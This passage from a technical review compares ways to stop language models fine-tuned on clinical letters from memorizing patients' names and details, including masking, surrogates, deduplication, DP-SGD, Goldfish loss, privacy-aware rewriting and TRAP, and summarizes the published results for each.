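Yermilov and colleagues also fine-tuned BART, a model that rewrites text, to summarize news articles. They trained it on original articles, on articles with numbered placeholders and on articles with matched surrogates. The replacements covered places and organizations as well as people.

| Training text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.82 | 20.13 |
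| Placeholders, names found by spaCy | 41.59 | 19.17 |
| Surrogates, names found by spaCy | 41.93 | 19.38 |
| Placeholders, names found by Flair | 39.05 | 17.52 |
| Surrogates, names found by Flair | 40.25 | 18.04 |

ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. Surrogates scored slightly better than placeholders with either tagger, but the choice of tagger mattered more. Yermilov and colleagues explain that Flair finds more names and so changes more of the text. The better scores with spaCy therefore come partly from leaving more real names in the data. A third score, ROUGE-L, fell by about 7 points even with spaCy, so the researchers may have calculated it differently for the original text. On film reviews, where the model only had to judge whether a review was positive, every kind of replacement lowered the score by less than one point.

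Summaries can be scored against a reference, but a clinic whose model will write new letters needs scores for free text. The closest evidence comes from *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to write European Court of Human Rights cases. Each training example was a case preceded by a list of its real names and other identifiers. To generate a new case, the researchers gave the model a list of invented identifiers. One version was trained with a loss that treated identifiers differently from other words.

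The researchers then trained a second model on the generated cases and measured its perplexity on real ones.

| Identifiers found by | Training loss | MAUVE | Perplexity on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Ordinary | 0.82 | 10.5 |
| Human annotators | Altered | 0.83 | 10.2 |
| Presidio | Ordinary | 0.76 | 12.1 |
| Presidio | Altered | 0.78 | 11.7 |

Changing how the loss treats identifiers did not reduce fidelity, and replacing the human annotators with Presidio did more harm than the altered loss could offset. But the differences between the two losses are small, and the test set had only 127 cases. More importantly, the model's input contained the real names in both versions, so this is not a test of training on masked text.

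The paper concludes that the altered loss gives more diverse output, but it doesn't measure diversity separately. Its evidence is that the output overlaps less with the training cases (ROUGE-2 fell from 0.017 to 0.011). This shows novelty, but the model could have got the same score by writing 127 new cases that were very similar to each other. No published study seems to give a separate diversity score for a language model fine-tuned on text with only the personal names masked, or to compare its MAUVE score with that of a model trained on the original names. It is therefore unclear whether masking names makes a model's letters more alike.

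#### Filling the gaps before training

Vats, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models*, tried to repair masked text before training on it. A tagger found people, places, organizations and other entities, and a program replaced them with [MASK]. RoBERTa or another model then filled the gaps from left to right. The goal was to find a word that fits each gap, not to restore the original.

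Vats and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on each version and measured its perplexity on the same unmasked test text, so the rows in each column are comparable:

| Training text | Phone conversations | Reddit | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.3 | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| [MASK] | 41.7 | 82.3 | 204.0 |
| [MASK], left out of the loss | 41.6 | 79.8 | 198.2 |
| RoBERTa's best suggestion | 39.5 | 78.4 | 118.2 |
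| One of its ten best, at random | 38.7 | 77.4 | 98.7 |
| The same, after fine-tuning RoBERTa | 38.5 | 76.8 | 157.8 |

The best repair came within 3 percent of the original on phone conversations and within 1 percent on Reddit comments. On the newspaper text, where the tagger had masked 9.1 percent of the words, the best result was still 14 percent worse. On all three datasets, choosing at random from ten suggestions worked better than always taking the best one, so it helps to vary the substitutes. Fine-tuning RoBERTa beforehand made the newspaper result much worse, perhaps because there were only 6,000 sentences and many had gaps.

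Most of the very high perplexity of 204 may come from the entities themselves. If they account for the whole rise, and are as common in the test text as in the training text, each entity word became about 9 nats harder to predict. The effect on a real task was much smaller. Vats and colleagues used the newspaper models to help a speech recognizer, which got 10.6 percent of words wrong with the model trained on original text, 11.3 percent with the [MASK] version and 11.1 percent with the best entity repairs. Masking added less than one error per hundred words, and filling the gaps removed little of that increase.

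They did not measure how often the suggestions restored the real name, which matters for privacy. Wang and colleagues' test showed that a language model can often guess a common or famous name from context. A program that draws names from a list avoids this risk but may choose names that fit less well.

#### Crude substitutes

Dummy values can protect the originals but still make the model worse. In *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*, Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a tagger on medical reports to find addresses, contact details and ID numbers. An attacker could use the tagger's confidence to infer which values had been in its training data. The attack's AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 for the easiest category (0.5 is no better than guessing).

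When Ali and colleagues replaced the addresses and phone numbers with random dummy ones before training, the attack did about as well as chance, because the tagger had never trained on the values the attacker was looking for. But the tagger became significantly worse at recognizing the original kinds of addresses and phone numbers. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the simple generator that produced the dummy values. Addresses in medical reports may be just a city or a postcode, and the dummy ones did not vary in this way.

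The reports came from the i2b2 dataset, whose creators had already replaced the patients' details with handmade substitutes, as Landes and colleagues describe. The "original" addresses in this experiment were therefore invented. The tagger learned well from carefully invented addresses and badly from crude ones, so the experiment doesn't show that replacement itself makes a model worse. It didn't test personal names, but crude surrogates could cause the same problem there if they all had the form "Jane Keller" while real letters contain initials, double surnames and nicknames.

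#### An assistant that improved

Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, reports the opposite result for a support assistant at a Romanian government agency. For each question, the assistant finds similar old support tickets and gives them to a language model, which drafts an answer. The agency did not fine-tune this model, so the result concerns text in the prompt, not training data.

A program replaced usernames, tax codes, project codes and similar identifiers in the tickets with typed tags such as "<user>". The assistant then passed 23 of 27 automatic checks, up from 20. The new passes were for drafts of database commands. Before masking, the model had copied a previous applicant's values from an old ticket into the new command. With the tags, it wrote a template for staff to complete.

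The explanation is plausible, since Mușetoiu could see the change in the transcripts, but there were only three checks, and the model's answers varied somewhat between runs. A configuration error was also cutting off the beginning of long prompts at the time. Masking changes the length of a ticket, so it may have changed which instructions the model received. The program also did not yet mask full names in ordinary prose. Mușetoiu added that later, after the assistant revealed a technician's name.

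In the same system, false detections put two common Romanian words on the list of usernames. The program masked them throughout the tickets for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 pieces of text. Mușetoiu responded by rejecting any supposed username that occurs in more than 1,000 of the 15,073 tickets. A clinic could use a similar rule, with an exception for its own doctors, whose names may well appear that often.

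### Adding names after generation

Tags in the output can be useful if a program fills them in afterwards. The clinic's model might write "We saw Ms [PERSON_1] again", and the letter software would insert the name from the patient's file. For invented letters or stories, the program can draw a name from a list. The model doesn't need to learn any names, but it must use the numbered tags correctly. If it mixes up [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], the software will put a real patient's name next to someone else's diagnosis.

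Replacing the tags with invented names can also hide leaks. If the model has memorized a real patient's history and the program inserts "Keller", the letter looks like fiction but still contains that history, and it may seem to be about a real Ms Keller. If the model also outputs a real surname that the masking missed, the invented names make it harder to spot. Leak tests should therefore run before the program fills in the tags.

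A clinic could also use a language model to generate the names, but current models use a few names far too often. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, and the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara" appeared in 26.5, 16.7 and 13.1 percent, respectively. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

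Masking did not cause this. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and found the words somewhat more often in the stories used for its later training, but in only 3,053 of 78,958. They suspect, but did not test, that this stage favors harmless stories over those with adult content or copyrighted characters. A clinic that measures the range of names in its fine-tuned model's output therefore needs the same measurement from the untuned model, or it may blame masking for a pattern that existed before fine-tuning.

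Banning a model's most frequent names reduces repetition, but the model can then overuse other names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Without any countermeasure, two characters from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3 percent of the time on average. When the prompt banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the figure fell to about 1.6 percent, but nearly nine tenths of the remaining matches involved names that had not been frequent before. Under the ban, one Gemma model named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, named 78 of them Zorvath.

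Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that bans displace the concentration instead of removing it. In their figures, bans did some of both, since the total fell by more than three quarters. The new names were also less natural. The share found in an official register of given names fell from 52 to 20 percent in English and from 43 to 9 percent in German.

In another test, the models wrote each story with tags such as [CHAR_1] and chose the names in a second step. Elara was still the most frequent name for 8 of 19 models, so separating the names from the story does not help much if the same model chooses them.

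A version that kept count of the names worked far better. The model proposed five sets of names for each story, and a program rejected any set containing a name that was already too frequent in the model's stories. If every set failed, the program took the one with the least overused names. The chance of a match fell to 0.4 percent, and the share of real names stayed much closer to the original level, at 44 percent in English and 42 percent in German. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Names make up so little of a story that Distinct-2 hardly changed under any of the methods, so a general diversity score can look normal even when one in five characters has the same name.

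Language models' habit of overusing certain names could also get into training data. If a clinic has a language model invent its surrogate names, many of the masked letters may use the name Elara, and a model fine-tuned on them will learn to use it even more. Drawing the surrogates from a long list of names avoids this.

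## Masking compared and combined with other defences

Masking changes a few words in each letter but not the training method. A clinic could also remove repeated letters, rewrite every letter, or limit how much any one letter can affect the model during training. These defences don't depend on a list of names, so they may protect the names that a detector misses and the private details around them.

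### How the alternatives work

Removing duplicates helps because much memorization comes from repetition. Borkar and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, such as copies with a new date, which exact matching would miss. They counted two texts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either, was at least 0.8.

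Two copies of a 100-word letter each contain 96 runs of five words. If the copies differ in one surname, they share 91 of the 101 distinct runs between them, a similarity of 0.90, and the deduplication program removes one copy. If a masking program has put different surrogates in four separate places, the copies share 76 of 116 runs, a similarity of 0.66, and both remain. The clinic should therefore also look for near-duplicates before surrogates replace the placeholders. Deduplication does not protect a patient who has ten different letters, because it keeps all of them.

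DP-SGD limits how much one record can change the model. For each record in a batch, the program computes the gradient $g_i$, the change to the weights that this record calls for. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the program shrinks it to that length. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size $B$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

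DP-SGD formally guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a common setting, that factor is about 3,000, so the guarantee is loose. It also applies to a single record. For 64 copies of the same record, $\varepsilon$ grows to 512 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful, although the noise added during training may still help in practice.

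*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Goldfish loss, which excludes some tokens, such as one in four, from the training loss. When the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it has to predict the excluded tokens without having been trained to do so, and a wrong prediction usually leads it away from the original text.

Their example shows why the length of the text matters. A model that gives every token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.999 will reproduce 256 tokens correctly 77 percent of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and each guess is right 95 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 1 percent. For a 16-token passage, which is longer than most names, the same guessing lowers the figure only from 98 to 75 percent.

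Goldfish loss uses a hash of the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to leave out of the loss, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time. If the gaps were random, the model would eventually train on every token as the passage was repeated. Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none with Goldfish loss, though membership inference still worked almost as well. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that leaving out 2 percent of tokens prevented near-exact copying of book passages after 128 exposures.

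In rewriting, a language model writes a new version of each record, and the clinic trains only on the new versions. With a plain rewriting prompt, the clinic instructs the model to paraphrase the record and keep every medical fact. With a privacy-aware prompt, the clinic instructs the model to substitute a plausible fictional detail for any that is rare enough to help identify the patient, and to leave common clinical information unchanged.

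### Six ways to train on the same records

Zhao and colleagues compared most of these defences in a single experiment. They generated 5,000 synthetic patient records for training, each with a name, an address, a social security number, a date of birth, medical problems and medicines. They added the 100 canaries with made-up medicines. Each canary had a fabricated identity, and its other details came from one of the ordinary records. They divided the canaries into five groups of 20 and planted the groups 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64 times, so canaries made up 2,340 of the 7,340 training records.

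They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B-Base and GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA for two epochs in six ways:

- directly on the records;
- after masking with placeholders, using the OpenAI Privacy Filter;
- with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$;
- with Goldfish loss, leaving out about one token in four;
- after plain rewriting;
- after privacy-aware rewriting.

The rewriting model was either GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. To measure exposure, Zhao and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the text that preceded the made-up medicine in the original record, then ranked that medicine among 6,301 candidates. The maximum exposure is 12.62 bits, and random guessing averages about 1.44 bits.

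| Method | Exposure, Qwen | Exposure, GPT-OSS | Ranked first, Qwen | Ranked first, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Masking | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish loss | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Rewriting, GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting, Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |
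| Privacy-aware rewriting, GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |

Masking made almost no difference, including to the probability of generating the medicine. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen generated the medicine 16 percent of the time if it had appeared in one record and 99 percent of the time if it had appeared in 64. With masking, the figures were 7 and 94 percent.

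These figures also suggest roughly what deduplication could do, since it would reduce 64 copies to one. It would help GPT-OSS-20B far more. That model wrote the medicine 69 percent of the time when the canary appeared 64 times in the training data, but only about once in 37,000 attempts when it appeared once. The estimate is rough because each group had different medicines and every model also trained on the repeated canaries, which may have made the single ones easier to memorize.

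#### Why masking failed this test

The secret was a medicine, and the Privacy Filter looks for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. In the record that Zhao and colleagues print in full, it replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but left her date of birth and everything after it. Even a filter that caught every name would have left "Velfazvastatin" in the text. The experiment therefore tests whether masking also protects other facts in a record. Because it doesn't measure how often the models output patients' names, it gives no reason to doubt that masking reduces name leakage.

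The test prompts contained the patients' real names, which the model had not seen in training if the filter found them. The model still wrote the medicine, so it didn't need the name as a cue. Each record has a long list of problems and medicines, which is probably enough to identify it without the name. A short clinic letter offers fewer cues, so removing the name might matter more there.

Masking also gave results close to those of direct fine-tuning when the prompt was only a question with the patient's name and the medicine's first letter. This is odd, because a model trained with masking should not have learned the names. Perhaps the model had learned the made-up medicines as words, since some appeared in 64 records and only a few can start with any given letter. The exposure test has the same weakness, because its candidates did not include the other 99 planted medicines. A model that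 had learned all 100 words, but not which patient took which, could still rank the right one first. The generation probabilities are better evidence that the models linked a medicine to its record.

#### How to read the other results

With Goldfish loss, the share of attempts in which Qwen wrote the medicine levelled off at 30 to 40 percent as the number of copies grew. This is about the probability that no token of the medicine's name falls in a gap, which is $(3/4)^3$, or 42 percent, for a three-token name and 32 percent for a four-token name. Identical copies have identical gaps, so adding copies does not change which tokens the model trains on. Of the surnames that the detector missed, a model trained with Goldfish loss would train on every token of some and, by chance, skip part of others.

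DP-SGD looks best, but it made only about 29 updates over two epochs, with an average batch of 512 records, while the other methods made 3,670 with batches of 4. In the experiment with network identifiers, fewer updates explained most of DP-SGD's apparent benefit on three of four models. The same could be true here, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this with a run that used large batches without clipping or noise. DP-SGD also predicted held-out records worse than most of the other methods.

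How much DP-SGD reduces quality depends on the dataset. When Szep and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 discharge summaries, the score for follow-up plans fell only from 0.719 to 0.701, averaged over several runs. On 2,553 pathology reports, the F1 for extracting tumour details fell from 0.862 to 0.551. A clinic with a few thousand letters may see a drop closer to the one on the pathology reports.

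Plain rewriting lowered exposure by five or six bits, even though it kept the made-up medicine in the text. Part of this drop may come from the test, because the prompts used the original wording while the model had trained on the paraphrases. A prompt in the style of a paraphrase might recover more. Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 usually removed the medicine, which protects it under any prompt, but it sometimes failed. The fine-tuned model still produced one medicine, planted 16 times, in 0.5 percent of attempts, while the next most probable medicine in its group had a probability of about 1 in 100 billion.

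The results depend heavily on the quality of the rewriting model. The right medicine still ranked first for 24 percent of canaries after the small Qwen model rewrote the data with the privacy-aware prompt. In the record that Zhao and colleagues print, Qwen also changed a normal pregnancy to an ectopic one. GPT-5.5 rewrote that record more accurately. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the privacy-aware prompt with another example, in which the rewrite replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, a cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. They don't name the model that produced this rewrite.

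Zhao and colleagues conclude that privacy-aware rewriting gives the best balance of privacy and quality, because models trained on the rewritten records predicted held-out records nearly as well as models fine-tuned directly. However, both of their quality measures were perplexities, which an odd prescription would hardly affect. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the rewritten records. Its privacy scores closely tracked measured leakage (correlation 0.89), but records it scored higher for quality tended to produce worse models (correlation −0.64). A clinic could use such a judge to reject a leaky set of rewrites before training, but not to choose the most useful set.

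Each model was trained only once, so the small differences between masking and direct fine-tuning are weak evidence of a real difference. Privacy-aware rewriting with GPT-5.5 would require the clinic to send its records to an outside company, which may be what it wants to avoid.

### A penalty for knowing too much

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose TRAP, a method that needs neither a list of names nor a rewriting model. They randomly split the training records into two halves, then train a reference model on one half and the target model, which they intend to use, on the other. If the target gives a token a much higher probability than the reference does, it has probably learned something specific to its own records.

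TRAP adds a penalty for this advantage to the ordinary loss on each token:

$$-\log p(x_t) + w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \tau\bigr).$$

Here $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the target and reference models assign to the token in its context, $w$ is the penalty weight, and $\tau$ is the advantage allowed before the penalty applies, usually zero.

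If both models have a loss of 1.4 nats on "hand", the penalty is zero. If the reference has a loss of 4.9 nats on a piece of "Ostrivander" and the target has a loss of 1.9, the target has an advantage of 3 nats. With $w = 1$, the penalty cancels the ordinary training signal, so the target stops learning that token. With $w = 2$, the penalty reverses the signal, and the target assigns the token a lower probability until the advantage is gone.

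The protection depends on how the clinic splits its letters. If Ms Ostrivander has letters in both halves, the reference model also learns her name, and the penalty does not suppress it. The clinic would therefore have to remove duplicates and then split the letters by patient. A doctor whose name appears in hundreds of letters would still get no protection.

#### The student essays

The main test on realistic text used public student essays with labelled names, email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The curators had replaced the real details with substitutes. The target's half had 3,268 essays with 772 labelled details, and the comparison set of unseen essays had 48. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether four scores could separate the details in training essays from those in unseen ones. They report the result for the most successful score on a scale where 0 is chance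 and 1 is perfect separation.

An untrained copy of Pythia-70M, a very small model, has a loss of 3.91 nats per token on unseen essays.

| Method | Loss on unseen essays | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting | 3.48 | 0.62 |
| Goldfish loss, one token in four left out | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| TRAP, $w = 1$ | 3.42 | 0.42 |
| TRAP, $w = 2$ and $\tau = 0.05$ | 3.55 | 0.12 |
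| LoRA | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| LoRA with TRAP | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| DP-SGD with the AdamW optimizer, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 3.73 | 0.17 |

TRAP clearly beats Goldfish loss and dropout, and it reduces quality far less than differential privacy does. Its advantage over LoRA alone is small here, and with 48 unseen details, the gap between 0.21 and 0.17 could easily be noise.

TRAP's target also trains on only half of the data. LoRA trained on both halves reached a loss of 3.33 and a memorization score of 0.14, both better than LoRA with TRAP. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one of the four scores relies on a reference model that has not seen the target's data, and no such model exists for a target trained on everything. On the larger Pythia-1B, TRAP with LoRA had the better memorization score, 0.21 compared with 0.36 for LoRA on both halves, although its loss was slightly higher.

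Ustaomeroglu and colleagues excluded from their baselines every method that uses labels marking sensitive details. This ruled out masking, so their results don't show how TRAP compares with it. The results also combine seven kinds of personal detail, so there is no separate figure for names.

The best test for facts tied to a person is the set of clinical cases in which the model could learn to link an invented patient identifier to a diagnosis. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRAP roughly halved memorization, to 0.30, while the loss on new diagnoses rose from 1.62 to 1.71. LoRA reduced memorization further, to 0.20, but its loss on new diagnoses was 2.91. Because the training set has only 20 patients, memorization scores up to about 0.26 can arise by chance.

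#### Ordinary training settings

A clinic can limit memorization without any special defence by stopping training at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, as practitioners normally do. In the same experiments, training past that epoch increased memorization in most configurations, until about ten times as many epochs had passed. Stopping there still left a good deal of memorization on the essays, where it rose from the start. The ordinary text of the essays determines which epoch has the lowest loss, and the few names in them hardly affect it. In two runs of Pythia-1B, the first two epochs had almost the same validation loss, but memorization differed by a factor of about two. When two epochs are that close in validation loss, the earlier one is the safer choice.

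A lower learning rate also reduced memorization. On the essays, one of the scores rose from near chance at the lowest rate to about 0.5 at the highest. Higher rates led to more memorization even at the same training loss, so the effect was not only due to fitting the data faster. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could not explain this remaining effect.

Models memorized more of each example when they had fewer examples to train on. On the essays, extra passes over the smaller sets did not explain this. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. None of these settings brought memorization of personal details down to chance, and they helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text, such as the surname Ostrivander.

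### Which failures each defence addresses

After masking, a model fine-tuned on a clinic's records may still reproduce names the detector missed, facts that identify a patient without her name, and long passages of the training text. The table combines measured results with inferences from how the defences work.

| Defence | Missed names | Facts tied to a person | Copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
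| Masking | No | Only when someone asks by name | Little effect |
| Deduplication | Only in repeated text | Only in repeated text | Yes, if repeated |
| DP-SGD | Yes, if they occur in few records | Yes, with the same limit | Probably |
| Goldfish loss | By chance | By chance | Yes, if long |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | Probably | Yes, if the rewriting model notices them | Probably |
| TRAP | Probably, if the clinic splits by patient | Partly, in a small test | Not tested |

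Rewriting the fine-tuning text probably helps against copied passages, because in tests with planted book passages, a full paraphrase added at most about a third as much memorization as an exact copy. A strong rewriting model may also recognize an uncommon surname that the first detector missed, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

Masking is the most direct defence in the table for names that the detector finds. DP-SGD, Goldfish loss and TRAP leave those names in the text and are meant to limit what the model learns from them.

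### Combinations

In tests on the European court cases, masking combined with DP-SGD stopped both the extraction of names and membership inference, while masking alone did not stop both. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes Confidentially Redacted Training, which adds deduplication to masking and DP-SGD. The survey reports that this method achieves strong privacy and competitive perplexity. Of the tested methods, it comes closest to addressing all three failures, because deduplication removes repeated passages, masking hides the names that the detector finds, and DP-SGD limits what the model learns from the rest.

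Other tested combinations don't mask the fine-tuning data, and they don't always work better than one defence alone. Szep and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with DP-SGD, then used direct preference optimization to make it prefer masked continuations. They sampled 32 continuations for each prompt and counted correct names. The count was 91 after DP-SGD alone, 42 after preference training alone and 107 after both. The untuned model produced 82, so many of the correct names were guesses, but the combination lost the benefit of preference training.

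Hughes and colleagues had more success with PATCH, which disables the connections inside a fine-tuned model that contribute most to predicting names, places and mentions of race. On GPT-2 Medium, the share of training details that an attacker could extract fell from 8.5 to 1.2 percent, while perplexity rose only from about 9 to 10. Combining PATCH with DP-SGD brought the share below 1 percent on every model. On GPT-2 Large, however, about 80 percent of the few details that still came out were real, so an attacker could trust most of them.

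Nobody seems to have tested masking with Goldfish loss, but the choice of substitute would probably matter. *Apertus* describes a version that uses the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to leave out of the loss, so a small change in the text can change which ones are left out. If two copies of a letter have different surrogates, different tokens are left out after each name, which weakens the protection. Placeholders avoid this because they keep the copies identical. A clinic that prefers surrogates could have the program treat every name as the same tag when it chooses which tokens to leave out.

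Using TRAP on masked letters is also untested. The detector would already have removed most names, so TRAP could act on the missed ones and on unusual details such as a rare occupation. Masking before privacy-aware rewriting seems equally sensible. The clinic could replace names with placeholders on its own computers, so that few real names reach the outside model that replaces rare details. The clinic could then fill in surrogate names from its own list.

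A filter on the model's output could catch some of what remains, for example by blocking any name in the patient register. Furukawa and Oprea point out that such filters need no retraining but leave the memorized information in the model. The filters therefore help only if the clinic lets people query the model without sharing its weights.
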